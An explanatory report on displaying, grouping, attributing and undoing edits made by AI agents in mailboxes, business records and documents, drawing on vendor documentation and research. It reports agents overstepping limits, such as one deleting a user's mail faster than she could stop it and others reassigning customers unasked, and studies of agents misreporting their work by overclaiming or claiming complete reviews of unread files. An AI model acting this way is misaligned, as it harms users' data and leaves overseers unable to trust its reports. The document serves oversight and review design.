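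The agent began deleting mail. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and shut it down there. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete them. Both accounts rely on Yue's public statements, and neither makes clear whether she recovered the messages.

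A better display of the changes wouldn't have prevented the deletions. Yue knew what was happening, but the agent deleted mail faster than she could react. Afterwards the agent wrote itself a rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. That rule has the same weakness as the original instruction, because it depends on the model remembering and following it.

Software between the agent and the mailbox would have been more reliable, because it could have blocked every deletion until Yue clicked a button, whatever the agent remembered. A limit like Copilot's would also have helped, but only if it counted deletions across the whole job, since an agent could otherwise delete hundreds of emails in batches of five. Yue also needed a stop button on her phone that cut off the agent's access without waiting for the agent to respond.

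A display could have helped repair the mailbox by listing the deleted messages, with those from people she had written to at the top, and offering to restore them all. The software should build that list by comparing the mailbox before and after the agent's work, since an agent that has lost its instructions may also have lost track of what it deleted.

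## Showing edits to customer, staff and other business records

A mailbox doesn't keep a list of what an agent deleted, but many business systems do log changes to their records. For one of the three customers that the agent reassigned without being asked, an ideal entry in the field history would look like this:

| Record | Field | Old value | New value | Editor | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
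| Carver Hotels | Account owner | Priya | Sam | Office manager | 10:43 | Purchasing agent |

The editor is the account that made the change, and the source is the tool or process it came through. Without the source, this entry would look as though the manager had typed Sam's name.

### What the systems keep

Salesforce, Dynamics 365 and HubSpot store customer records, and Workday stores staff and payroll records. Their edit histories differ in what they cover, and ordinary users can't see some of them.

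| History | Fields covered | How much it keeps | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Field History Tracking | Up to 20 per type of record | 18 to 24 months | People viewing the record, and other software |
| Salesforce Field Audit Trail (paid extra) | Up to 200 per type of record | Everything, until someone deletes it | Other software only |
| Dynamics 365 auditing | Those an administrator turns on | Everything, by default | Users with an audit privilege |
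| HubSpot property history | All | 45 values per contact field, 20 per company or deal field | People viewing the record |
| Workday auditing | All changes that users make | No limit given | The Auditor security group |

The Salesforce limits come from Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail*. An earlier edition of Salesforce's guide gave 60 fields and ten years for the paid version, and Salesforce Ben, a site for administrators, still repeats the 60. Both the ordinary and paid versions cover only fields that somebody has switched on. If a company has 100 fields on its customer record, ordinary tracking leaves at least 80 without a history.

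Salesforce lists long text and multiselect fields among those it can't track. An older guide, Packt's *Setting and using field history tracking*, says ordinary tracking records that such a field changed, but not the old or new text. Either way, if the agent rewrites a page of notes about a customer, the manager can't get the original from the log. Deleting a customer's record in Salesforce also deletes its ordinary history. The paid archive keeps its copy of the history, but by default history goes there only after 18 months.

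Dynamics 365 stores its records in a database called Dataverse. According to Microsoft's *Manage Dataverse auditing*, an administrator must turn on auditing for the environment, the table and the column. The audit log cuts off values at about 5,000 characters. Microsoft also lists tables that can't be audited, including ProductPriceLevel, which holds the prices in a price list. If the manager kept prices there instead of in a workbook, the agent's price changes might leave no history. An administrator should test this, because a few tables are on both that list and Microsoft's list of tables that are audited automatically.

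According to HubSpot's *Export property history*, HubSpot limits the number of past values it keeps rather than their age. An agent that updates a company's status every hour would fill all 20 places in that history within a day, and the value from before the agent started would probably be gone.

Workday has the most complete record of the four. Its *Concept: Auditing* describes a log of every change a user makes, with the old value, new value, person and time, but an office manager outside the Auditor group can't open the log.

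If the agent's software saves the old values before the job starts, as it should for files and settings, it can show which customers the agent reassigned even if nobody turned on change tracking for account owners.

### Looking for three changes in 300 records

If tracking were on for every field in Salesforce, the manager would find each customer's changes in a list on that customer's record. Opening 300 records at 15 seconds each would take 75 minutes, and the manager would have to know that the supplier update might also have changed the owners.

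These histories are organized by record because people usually ask about one record, such as "Who changed this customer's address?" Workday's *Reference: Auditing-Related Reports* describes an audit trail report that also starts from one item and adds changes to related items. Someone who delegated a task instead asks, "What did the agent change this morning?"

Dynamics 365 has a summary of all audited changes and a history for each record, but the two require separate privileges. Microsoft warns that the summary's record filter doesn't work. HubSpot users can export the history of one field for every customer, including the source of each change, but they need permission to export data and to edit all records of that type. The manager would also have to choose the account owner field in advance, and the exported file wouldn't include changes to other fields.

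HubSpot's *View a record's property history* lists the history's columns as "Changed to", "Date" and "Source", so a manager checking a change of owner has to find the old owner in an earlier row. Showing the old owner beside the new one would save that step.

### Whose name is on the change

If every agent had its own name, users could quickly collect its changes by filtering by editor. Glean's *Agent identity* explains that, by default, an agent in its workplace software uses the identity of the person who started it, and that person appears in the audit log. An agent with its own account appears as the author, and a separate entry identifies the user or schedule that started it.

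Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents, also uses both arrangements. According to one answer on Salesforce's community site, a customer service agent runs under a dedicated account, while an agent for employees runs as whoever is logged in. According to another, the choice depends on whether people have to log in to reach the agent. If the manager's agent runs inside Salesforce, its 303 field changes could therefore look like the manager's own.

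If a company connects its agent, accounting program and newsletter tool through one shared account called "Integration", the history doesn't show which of them changed the owner. The company needs a separate account for each, and the log still has to record the person who gave the agent the task.

Users of ServiceNow, a system for staff and support requests, have complained when the agent's name or the name of the user who made the request was missing. *How to find AI agent updated history*, by divyanshupa, describes an agent that updates employees' medical policies. The history identified the editor only by an unrecognisable ID, which was different every time. One reply recommended querying database tables, which an HR assistant probably couldn't do. *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it instead*, from 2026, reports that the log showed "AI" instead of the user who had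 made the request. A reply defended this as correct because the agent had made the update. Showing both names would have resolved both complaints.

Even before AI agents arrived, HR software had trouble recording both who made an edit and whom they were acting for. In SAP's SuccessFactors, when one employee stands in for another and edits a record, the "last modified by" field shows the absent employee's name, according to SAP. Only a separate audit tool shows who made the edit. Job and pay history can show that one person acted "on behalf of" another, but the note disappears when the change starts a workflow, according to SAP's *Job History / Comp History time stamp does not show proxy user*.

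Even a dedicated account may not ensure that an agent's edits appear under its own name. SAP's *Changes in a case updated by CX AI Toolkit are showing the wrong user* describes an agent that had such an account, but when someone ran the agent from its test screen, the case's history showed the tester's name. SAP calls this standard behaviour.

When an agent acts for a user in Workday, the log lists the agent under "By User" and the person under "On Behalf Of User", according to Workday's *Agent Security*. An agent that runs on a schedule is listed alone because nobody requested that particular run.

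### Automations that run after the agent's edit

Many companies set up rules that change records automatically. Suppose an agent makes Sam the owner of the Carver Hotels account. A rule might then move the customer's two open quotes to the new owner and email the buyer an introduction from Sam. The agent's command log would contain only the change of account owner.

Comparing the records before and after the job would find the quotes but not explain them. In *Why is Marketo the Last Modified User for data that it did not update?*, Chris_Willis1 (2024) describes a confusing case in which Salesforce listed Marketo, Adobe's marketing program, as the last editor of data that had nothing to do with marketing, while Marketo's own log attributed the update to Salesforce. Possibly, Marketo made a small edit and a Salesforce automation then changed other fields under the same account.

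HubSpot makes these changes easier to separate because its history can list "Workflow", its term for an automation, as the source. But a workflow that ran at 10:44 may have responded to a colleague's edit instead of the agent's. The display should attribute a change to the agent only if the system recorded that the agent's edit started the workflow, or if the workflow responds to a field that only the agent changed. Otherwise, "May have followed from the agent's change" is more accurate.

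Salesforce Ben warns that when an automation runs with system-level access, Salesforce's history leaves out changes to fields that the current user doesn't have permission to see. If the new owner triggers a change to a credit limit hidden from the manager, neither the record nor its history would alert the manager. To catch it, the company would need a check that runs under an account with wider access.

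Reversing the first edit may not reverse the others. Restoring Priya is also a change of owner, so it could trigger the same rule, which would move the quotes back but send the customer another introduction. The undo button should mention this:

> Make Priya responsible for Carver Hotels again? Her 2 quotes will also move back, and the customer will get a new introduction email.

HubSpot's *Restore workflow CRM property changes* describes a more precise tool, available to Enterprise customers, that reverses only the values one workflow changed in a chosen period. It would help if a faulty workflow had changed hundreds of records. The manager could also use it to reverse changes the workflow made after a colleague's legitimate edit.

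### What vendors have added for agents

Vendors have started to label agents' changes, though the labels often appear in places meant for administrators.

| Place | What it shows | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| HubSpot property history | The agent's name and creator | People viewing the record |
| HubSpot audit log, for edits made through Claude | The user and the Claude connector | Super Admins, the highest level of administrator |
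| Dynamics 365 audit log | The agent, affected columns and time | Administrators |
| Workday's agent audit report | The agent and the person it acted for | People with access to agent security reports |

HubSpot's label is the only one of the four that an ordinary user will probably see. It was in beta for custom agents in August 2026, according to HubSpot's list of change sources. The label links to the agent and names its creator, so if a colleague built the agent, the label won't name the manager who ran it.

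Changes by these agents are harder to reverse than changes by people. HubSpot's "Restore" button appears only beside manual edits, imports and workflow changes. HubSpot's *Restore CRM changes* describes a bulk tool that goes back 14 days and previews each current value beside the last known one. Only Super Admins can use it, and the sources they can select include connected apps but not HubSpot's own agents. The quick undo described in *Undo property value changes* doesn't cover connected apps either. Otherwise, users have to export the field's history, copy the old values into a new file and import it.

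An outside agent can also bypass some of the checks that people face. Claude can update HubSpot records through a connector, but HubSpot warns that a company's custom validation rules don't apply to those updates. A rule that stops a salesperson from moving a deal to the wrong stage might therefore not stop Claude. The connector updates at most 10 records at a time, so the manager's 300 records would take 30 batches. The manager needs a warning for any value that the normal form would have rejected, rather than 30 requests for approval.

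Microsoft's *Dataverse Auditing* (2025) announced audit events for AI agents and a summary that administrators can filter by agent type. In a later notice, reproduced by itelio, Microsoft planned a June 2026 public preview of separate Dataverse accounts for agents. But another notice on itelio warned that from May 2026, new Dataverse events in Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, would no longer include old and new values. An administrator using Purview could then see that an agent changed a customer account's owner, but would have to return to Dataverse to see who the previous owner was.

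HubSpot's Agent Inbox comes closer to what the manager needs because it has a page for each agent run. HubSpot's *Run agents and review output* says the page includes who started the run, its status, the agent's reasoning steps and the sources it used, but doesn't mention a list of changed fields. The manager could read why the agent updated the supplier without learning that three customers had a new owner.

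To add such a list, the software has to connect each change to a run. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* shows how programmers' tools do this. Each entry from an agent's session includes a session number and the user who started the session, so one search can find all of a session's entries. A business system could store a task number in the same way and pass it to any automation that the task triggers.

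Until then, the agent's developer can keep the numbers in a separate log. Relying on the vendor's log could exclude smaller customers, because HubSpot gives only Enterprise accounts automated access to its audit logs (*Retrieve audit logs*, 2026).

### One page for each task

The manager's page could begin with the request, "Update the supplier's name and prices, and tell the affected customers", followed by the changes to records:

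| Customer | What changed | Before | Now | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carver Hotels | Person responsible for this customer | Priya | Sam | The agent |
| Harbour Café | Person responsible for this customer | Priya | Sam | The agent |
| Millhouse | Person responsible for this customer | Omar | Sam | The agent |
| All 300 | Supplier | Alder Supplies | Birch Supplies | The agent |
| Carver Hotels | Person responsible for 2 open quotes | Priya | Sam | An automation, after the new owner |

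The 300 supplier updates appear on one line here so that the owners stay visible. The automated change is listed after the agent's direct edits, with a link to the edit that caused it. The manager can then decide about the owner before deciding what to do with the quotes.

A database may store the owner under "OwnerId", with a code instead of Sam's name. For the second column, the software should look up the person's name and use the field label from the company's own screens, with an explanation if the label is unclear. An administrator can write these explanations once for the most important fields, which is safer than having a language model reword them for every task.

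Some automations run hours later, and Microsoft warns that entries in its audit log can also be late. The page should therefore show when the software last checked, for example "Checked at 10:52; two automations are still running". It should also notify the manager if another change appears.

### Pay, status and consent

Some fields deserve a separate line and a question beforehand, even if the user requested the change. Workday's release notes from autumn 2026 list tools that let agents add or remove a bank account, change payment elections (the settings for how an employee gets paid) and delete a dependant. A mistake in a bank account could send an employee's next salary to a stranger. The line should include the date by which somebody has to catch it:

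> From 30 November, Ana's salary will go to the account ending 4471; before, it went to the account ending 0920.

Ana should get this message too, because she can recognise the wrong account immediately and the person who gave the agent the task probably can't. If the agent also changed her email address, the message should go to the old one.

The page must not reveal pay to people who normally can't see it. When a Workday agent acts for a user, it needs both the user's permission and its own, so the user should already have access to the field. An agent that runs on a schedule uses only its own permissions, so it could change a salary that the page's reader isn't allowed to see. In that case, the page could show "One pay field changed; Payroll needs to check it" and send the values to Payroll.

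A change to a status field can look harmless because it is only a few words long. If "On leave" becomes "Left the company", automations might stop the employee's pay and close their accounts. The line describing the edit should list those effects, and the software should save the labels used at the time. By default, Dynamics 365 shows old values under their current labels, so if an administrator later renames "On leave" to "Inactive", the history will show that the agent changed "Inactive". A setting preserves the original label, but it appears only in the summary of all changes, not in the record's own history.

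Consent is different because the value in the field is supposed to reflect a decision by somebody else. Suppose the agent changes a customer's marketing consent from "No" to "Yes" so that the price update can go out. "Omar has agreed to marketing emails" would turn the agent's mistake into a statement about Omar. The line should describe the effect and show whether there is any evidence for the new value:

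> Omar will now get marketing emails, which he had opted out of. The agent didn't link to a message or form in which he agreed.

Salesforce's paid archive can keep the history of several kinds of consent record, which would show when the value changed but not whether Omar had agreed. The agent should therefore have to attach his message or form giving consent before it can change the field.

Companies will differ about which other fields belong in this group. Kami Workforce's *Audit Trail report* describes a small HR product that lets authorised users choose the sensitive fields. The product shows old and new values, flags changes that look suspicious and separates edits by people from those by bulk imports or the system. Users need permission to open the report, and its entries are deleted after six months. A manager who delegates work to an agent needs the same information about that task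 without access to everyone else's records.

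## Summarising hundreds of edits at once

The manager's page can show 300 supplier updates on one line because they are all the same change. They came from a bulk edit, one instruction that changes many records, cells, files or messages. Software can find repeated changes like these in five steps.

1. It writes every edit in the same form, as an item, a property, an old value and a new value.
2. It groups the edits by property, then by the rule that turned the old values into the new ones.
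3. It compares the groups with the user's request.
4. It shows unexpected groups first, with the smallest at the top.
5. It lets the user open any group to see each edit inside it.

The common form in step 1 covers more than customer records. For the manager's open link, the item is Prices.xlsx, the property is who can open it, the old value is "5 people" and the new one is "anyone with the link". If the agent edits a field several times, the software keeps only the first old value and the last new one. *Version Control System for Data with MatrixOne* (2026) describes a database that similarly collapses all the operations on one record into a single insertion, deletion or update. Access settings need an exception, because someone may have used a link that was open for only ten minutes.

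For step 2, the software tries simple rules first. It checks whether the edits have the same old and new values, then whether they have the same new value, and then whether the same arithmetic explains them, such as adding 5%. It can also group formulas by their relative references. Edits that fit no rule go in a group of their own. Developers who need more rules can start from the list by Xiong and colleagues, who studied 921 lines of data-cleaning code and described 103 ways a table can change.

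Step 3 needs a list of expected changes, such as "Change the supplier from Alder Supplies to Birch Supplies for every customer who has Alder". A language model can draft this list from the request, but should do so before the agent starts, because a model that has already seen the edits might list whatever the agent did as an expected change.

The list also helps the software find items that should have changed but didn't. *SpreadCluster* (2017) gives an example in which someone reused a June workbook for July. Every 30 in the formulas should have become 31, but the one in cell E15 stayed the same, so a list of edits can't include it.

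In outline, the program looks like this:

```
for each item, before and after the job:
    for each property whose value differs:
        save (item, property, old, new)

group the saved edits by property, then by rule of change

for each group:
    expected = the request covers this property and this rule

missed = items the request covers that did not change

show unexpected groups, smallest first
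show missed items
show expected groups
let the user open any group
```

The manager's customer records produce 303 entries at step 1, including these:

| Item | Property | Old | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carver Hotels | Supplier | Alder Supplies | Birch Supplies |
| Carver Hotels | Account owner | Priya | Sam |
| Harbour Café | Account owner | Priya | Sam |
| Millhouse | Account owner | Omar | Sam |

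The 300 supplier entries have the same old and new values. The three owner entries have different old values but the same new one, so "changed to Sam" covers them. Only the supplier group matches the request, and no customer still has Alder, so the display needs two lines:

> **Account owner: 3 records changed to Sam. You didn't ask for this.** Carver Hotels and Harbour Café were Priya's, and Millhouse was Omar's. [Restore owners]
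>
> Supplier name: 300 records changed from Alder Supplies to Birch Supplies, as you asked. No customer still has Alder. [See all]

The groups should be sorted by more than size. A group of 250 reassigned customers should come before a supplier update that affected 40 records, but changes that expose a file to strangers or send money to a new account should come before both.

### Why checking a random sample is a weak substitute

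The manager could instead open 20 of the 300 records at random. The sample misses all three reassigned customers only if they are all among the 280 unopened records, and the chance of that is:

(280 × 279 × 278) ÷ (300 × 299 × 298) = 0.81

The sample therefore includes at least one of the three about 19% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the manager would have to open 189 records, which takes 47 minutes at 15 seconds each. Even then, the chance of opening all three is only about 25%, although a manager who found one wrong owner would probably look for others.

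These figures also assume that the manager notices every wrong owner in the records they check. If they noticed only 63%, the rate at which Panko's students found spreadsheet errors, they would find a mistake in the 20 records only 12% of the time.

A clean sample can be falsely reassuring. If the manager checks 20 of the 300 records and finds no errors, up to about 40 of the 300 could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level.

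Sampling works well when errors are common and the aim is to estimate how common. Suppose an agent sorts 3,000 old customer enquiries by topic and gets one in five wrong. A random sample of 20 will include at least one error about 99% of the time. If the manager checks 100 at random and finds 20 errors, the true error rate is probably between 12% and 28%, which is precise enough to decide whether the agent should redo the job. But the sample doesn't identify the hundreds of other wrongly sorted enquiries.

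Checking a few records after grouping is also reasonable. Once the software has confirmed that 300 records changed in the same way, the manager can open two or three to see what the change looks like on a customer's page.

### Research on summarising changes

Database researchers have built several systems that describe the differences between two versions of a table. They have mostly tested whether the descriptions are accurate, and there is much less evidence on whether the descriptions help people find mistakes.

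He, Meliou and Fariha (2024), in *ChARLES*, describe a system that looks for the rules behind changed numbers. In their example, nine employees all had bonuses of 10% of their salary in 2016. The 2017 bonuses look irregular, but a few rules explain them:

| Employees | Change in bonus |
|---|---|
| With a PhD | 5% more, plus $1,000 |
| With a master's degree and at least 3 years' service | 4% more, plus $800 |
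| With a master's degree and less than 3 years' service | 3% more, plus $400 |
| With a bachelor's degree | No change |

To find such rules, ChARLES fits a straight line to all the numbers, groups the employees by their distance from it, and then fits a new line to each group. It gives each possible summary a score:

score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × interpretability

The user can set α anywhere from 0 to 1, and the default of 0.5 weights the two parts equally. Summaries count as more interpretable if they have fewer rules, simpler conditions, rounder numbers and larger groups. The paper illustrates the conflict between the two parts with a much shorter summary, "Everyone receives about 6% increase on last year's bonus". It is easy to read, but two employees got no increase.

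This score suits an analyst who wants to understand a trend, but it could hide the changes that the manager needs to see. Suppose accuracy meant the share of 300 records that a summary described correctly. Leaving out three exceptions would lower accuracy by one percentage point and the score by half a point. Giving the exceptions a separate line could easily lower the score by more than that by reducing interpretability, so the summary without them would score higher. Developers can use the method of finding rules, but they should rank the groups differently.

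ChARLES also works only on numbers in tables where nobody has added or deleted rows. The researchers demonstrated it on public salary data from Montgomery County, Maryland, and didn't report a user test.

Explain-Da-V handles more kinds of change, including text and added or deleted rows and columns. In an example from Shraga and Miller (2023), *Explaining Dataset Changes for Semantic Data Versioning with Explain-Da-V (Technical Report)*, the system infers that one film disappeared from a table because its running time was missing, and that a new column converts minutes to hours.

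Shraga and Miller tested Explain-Da-V on 342 versions of five datasets, with 1,702 changes. They mainly measured the share of values that a proposed rule could reproduce. Explain-Da-V averaged between 0.73 and 0.93, depending on the dataset, while the best competing method averaged between 0.26 and 0.44. However, Shraga and Miller had built these tests, and many of the changes involved numbers, which the competing methods weren't designed to explain. On an existing set of tests, the scores were closer, at 0.82 for Explain-Da-V and 0.78 for the best competing method.

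The explanations were scored for how understandable they were, using a formula that counts the parts of each rule. Nobody was asked to read the rules, so the scores can't show whether an office manager would understand them.

*The Past Still Matters* (2025) criticises Explain-Da-V for being too slow to train on large collections of data and for explaining each pair of tables separately, although a table may go through several connected edits. An agent's software can avoid the second problem because it has an ordered log of the agent's commands.

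*Data Profiling for Change Rules* (Sharma and Chiang, 2026) describes a method for finding normal patterns of change, which could help software recognise abnormal ones. For example, in blood tests sorted by red-cell count, one rule is that when the count rises by up to 2 from one row to the next, haemoglobin should rise by between 0.2 and 0.9. The method also takes related columns into account, because a large pay rise may be normal in a year when sales grew. It compares neighbouring rows in one table, so a developer would have to adapt it to compare data from before and after an agent's job. The experiments measured speed, and the method was on average 40% to 50% faster than existing ones.

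The most relevant test with people is of ColDeco, the tool that breaks a spreadsheet calculation into helper columns. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes a second feature, which groups rows by how the calculation behaves. The tool labels each value by simple properties, such as whether it is blank, an error or a positive number, and groups rows whose labels match. The user sees one row from each group and a count of its rows. In an example with 11 people's initials, nine rows are correct and two are blank because those people have no middle name. Each group takes up one line, so the fault is as visible as the correct result.

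In the study, 24 spreadsheet users checked calculations that a language model had written. They used the tool to find faults and considered all its features useful, but they wanted to know how it had chosen the groups. The manager's display should therefore include the reason for each group, such as "changed from Alder Supplies to Birch Supplies". The participants checked new calculations rather than edited records, so the study supports this design only indirectly.

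Grouping similar changes can make a long list much shorter. Poduri and Tailor (2025), in *Illuminating Patterns of Divergence*, report that SmartDiff, a commercial tool, sorted 9,986 differences into 13 groups and 198,302 into 16. They work for the company that makes SmartDiff and generated the test data, and real edits may be less regular.

The paper also reports that the median time to diagnose a problem fell from 18.9 to 10.8 minutes when a language model helped label the groups. This is weak evidence, because the paper doesn't give the number of participants and says that some user interactions were simulated. It also claims that diagnosis took ten hours with competing automated tools but 48 minutes by hand, which is hard to believe without an explanation.

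A correct rule may still be too abstract for the people who have to check it. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) concluded that its participants, who worked in marketing and sales, couldn't reliably verify an AI system's data analyses on their own. They often had trouble following its steps and considering the alternatives. A line such as "Credit limits rose by 5%" should therefore include a real example, like "Millhouse: from $2,000 to $2,100".

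### Mistakes that a group can hide

A rule can fit every record without capturing what a change means. Shraga and Miller found this with a table of basketball players, where a new column marked those with a "double double", meaning at least ten in two categories such as points and assists. Explain-Da-V's rule for the column was "more than 10 assists", which missed its meaning but fitted the table because every player with that many assists also had more than 10 points.

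The same could happen with the supplier update. Suppose staff had typed only "Alder" in the supplier field, and four of the 300 customers bought from Alder Timber, an unrelated company. All 300 edits would look identical. The software can catch this by checking whether the group divides on a related field:

> 296 of these customers have supplier number 118. **4 have supplier number 204, Alder Timber.**

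An expected group of edits can also contain a wrong value. Suppose the manager asks the agent to raise 300 customers' credit limits by 5%, and the limits total $600,000. Three checks would help, though each misses something another can catch.

| Mistake | Total before and after | Largest and smallest changes | Records that don't match the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit goes from $2,000 to $21,000 | Up 8.2% | Shows the record | Shows the record |
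| Two customers get each other's new limit | Up 5%, as expected | Shows both records | Shows both records |
| All 300 limits rise by 50% | Up 50% | Shows that every limit rose by 50% | Shows nothing if the software takes the rule from the edits |
| 40 average-sized limits stay the same | Up 4.3% | Shows nothing, because there was no edit | Shows all 40 if the software takes the rule from the request |

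The display can combine the checks in one line: "299 limits rose by 5%. **Millhouse went from $2,000 to $21,000.** The total rose by 8.2%." Text edits need only the check for records that don't match the rest. If one record has "Brich Supplies" and the other 299 don't, that record gets its own line.

ColDeco's grouping would miss the $21,000 limit, because the right and wrong limits are both positive numbers. This is a good reason to check extremes as well as categories.

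A count or an average can also hide one serious mistake. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested language models that choose studies for research reviews. In one review, processing the studies in batches raised the model's overall score from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 85 decisions got worse and only 29 improved. The score could rise because it gives more weight to finding relevant studies than to leaving out irrelevant ones.

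For the manager, "300 suppliers updated" might include one customer whose contract guarantees Alder products until March. The edit is the same as the other 299, so no comparison within the group will reveal it. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026), on corrections that affect several parts of a document, suggests that users could name critical items in advance or that a language model could put the riskiest edits first. Its authors haven't tested either idea. Naming the items in advance is safer because it doesn't depend on the model recognising the risk each time. If the manager has marked this contract as critical, the display can take the customer out of the group:

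> **Carver Hotels now has Birch as its supplier. You marked its contract as critical: "Alder products until March."**

### Undoing one group

A single "Undo all" button would restore the three customers' old owners, but it would also put Alder back on 300 records. The manager would then have to ask for the whole update again. Some people would probably leave the wrong owners in place instead.

Each group should therefore have its own undo button. The common form makes this fairly easy, because the software already has the item, property and old value for every edit. Like a single undo, a group undo skips records that colleagues have edited since. It then reports the result for the whole group, for example "Supplier restored for 297 customers. Colleagues have changed the other 3 since, so they stay as they are."

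Database snapshots can supply the old values. *Git4Data* (2026) describes a system that saves a named copy of a table, lets an agent work on a separate clone and lists the rows that differ. The software should restore only the group's values from the snapshot, because restoring all of it would have the same effect as "Undo all".

The manager may also want to undo part of a group, perhaps because Sam should look after Millhouse after all. In *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (2026), an expert corrects one description and the software proposes related corrections to other entries, each of which the expert can accept, reject or edit. An undo button could open a similar preview, with a ticked checkbox beside each of the three customers.

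Undoing a group can also trigger the same automated email for every customer in it. Before the manager confirms, the software should show how many emails will go out and, if the system allows it, offer to restore the records without sending them.

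## Descriptions written by a language model and differences computed by software

Most lines in the displays so far come from templates that software fills in with names and numbers. Agents usually end a job with a few sentences in which a language model describes what it did. A diff computed by software includes every difference in whatever it compares, but it gives a new payment term and a new font the same weight. A written description can explain what the changes were for and which ones matter, but it can also omit changes or include some that never happened.

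### Coverage and accuracy

Two measures make the comparison more precise:

coverage = real changes mentioned ÷ all real changes

accuracy = true statements ÷ all statements

Suppose the agent ends the manager's job with this description:

> I replaced Alder Supplies with Birch Supplies in the contract, added the new price formula to all 400 products, emailed the 30 affected customers and updated the supplier in all 300 customer records.

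| Statement | True? | Changes described correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New name in the contract | Yes | 18 |
| New formula for all 400 products | No, 399 | 399 |
| Email to the 30 affected customers | No, 29 | 29 |
| New supplier in 300 records | Yes | 300 |

Two of the four statements are true, so accuracy is 50%. The description covers 746 of the 754 changes, or 99%, but the eight it misses are all the unwanted ones, so its coverage of unwanted changes is zero. Counting the 12 grouped entries instead of the individual changes gives a coverage of 33%, which is closer to the description's value to the manager.

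A vaguer description could score better on both measures. "I updated the contract, the workbook and the customer records, and sent the emails" is entirely true, and a generous marker might count it as mentioning everything except the open link and the mail rule. To prevent this, a change should count as mentioned only if the reader could tell what it was, so "updated the contract" would not count as mentioning that the payment term went from 30 days to 60.

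A computed diff is complete only for what the software compares. If it compares the contract, the workbook and the customer records but not the mailbox or the settings, it finds 722 of the 754 changes (96%) and misses the link, the mail rule and the misdirected email.

### Descriptions from the agent's memory

A model can write its description from its memory of the job, from the two versions of the files, or from a computed list of changes. The three kinds of description look much the same to the user, but they have different kinds of errors.

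An agent's memory of a job is a running text that contains the request, the plan, the commands and the responses to them. If the agent planned 18 replacements and one failed, that text may include both the plan and the failure, but the model may still report 18 replacements.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports by coding agents against the records of each session. They found at least one false or unsupported statement in 162 of the reports (37%), and 100 of those reports had more than one. The researchers also counted statements that went further than the evidence, so some of the unsupported statements may have been true. The sessions came from programmers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may be different elsewhere.

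The researchers separately analysed 339 statements that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% of these overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". An office agent could edit a copy of a contract and report that the contract was up to date. Comparing the original before and after the job would show no changes.

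Agents also got simple counts wrong. One added four items to a list of six and reported that the list now had 14. Software avoids this mistake by comparing the list before and after the change.

But a diff shows what changed, not what effect the change had. Another agent raised the default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The agent had made the edit, but the page still requested only 100 results. If the manager's agent reported that customers could now see the new prices online, a diff of the workbook couldn't show whether the online shop used that workbook.

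A diff also can't show which files an agent has read, because reading a file doesn't change it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models review jobs, such as checking a set of mathematical proofs, and used the logs to see which files the agents had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The test was lenient, because a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened.

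Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. So if an agent reports that it "checked all 300 customer records", the software should replace that claim with a count from the command log, such as "Opened 214 of 300 customer records".

### How often descriptions match the changes

A large study of pull requests found much lower failure rates. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer or agent submits for review with a description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 of 23,247 agent-written pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

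The two studies measured different things, so this doesn't contradict the 37%. Gong and colleagues used a formula to check whether a description's length, the types of file it mentions and its language suit the changes. A description with one wrong number could easily pass. The formula also detected only 55% of the clear mismatches that people had identified in a test sample.

The researchers then manually classified 432 descriptions with partial or serious mismatches. In 45.4%, the main fault was describing a change that the agent hadn't made, and in 22.0% it was omitting a significant change. The formula had selected many of these examples, so the percentages partly reflect which faults it detects well.

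*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favourable to agents. It found that their descriptions were consistently close in meaning to the code changes, which is some reassurance that agents rarely describe a completely different job. However, "payment is due in 30 days" is also close in meaning to "payment is due in 60 days", so a description can have a high similarity score and still contain the kind of mistake the manager most needs to catch.

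All of these figures come from programming, where a reviewer can open the diff and understand it. Descriptions of office work might be more accurate, because renaming a supplier is simpler than repairing a database, or less accurate, because agents have fewer automatic tests to check that work against. The types of mistake probably apply to office work better than the error rates do.

### Descriptions from two versions

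A developer could give a model the old and new versions of a contract and ask what changed. This avoids relying on the agent's memory, but the model then has to find the differences itself.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 language models could identify deleted text, which is one part of describing changes to a document. Each model received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines missing, and was asked for the missing lines. The score combined the share of missing lines that a model named with the share of its answers that were right. The best model averaged 71.2% across poems, number sequences and code changes, but no model scored above 40.0% on the code changes.

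Three of the models were also tested on finding added lines, and scored almost 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. But the added lines came from *Harry Potter*, so they stood out more than a plausible new contract clause would.

The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem for contracts, where losing a single clause is more likely than losing a tenth of the text. The models tested were from early 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but a developer has little reason to rely on one when ordinary software can find every missing line.

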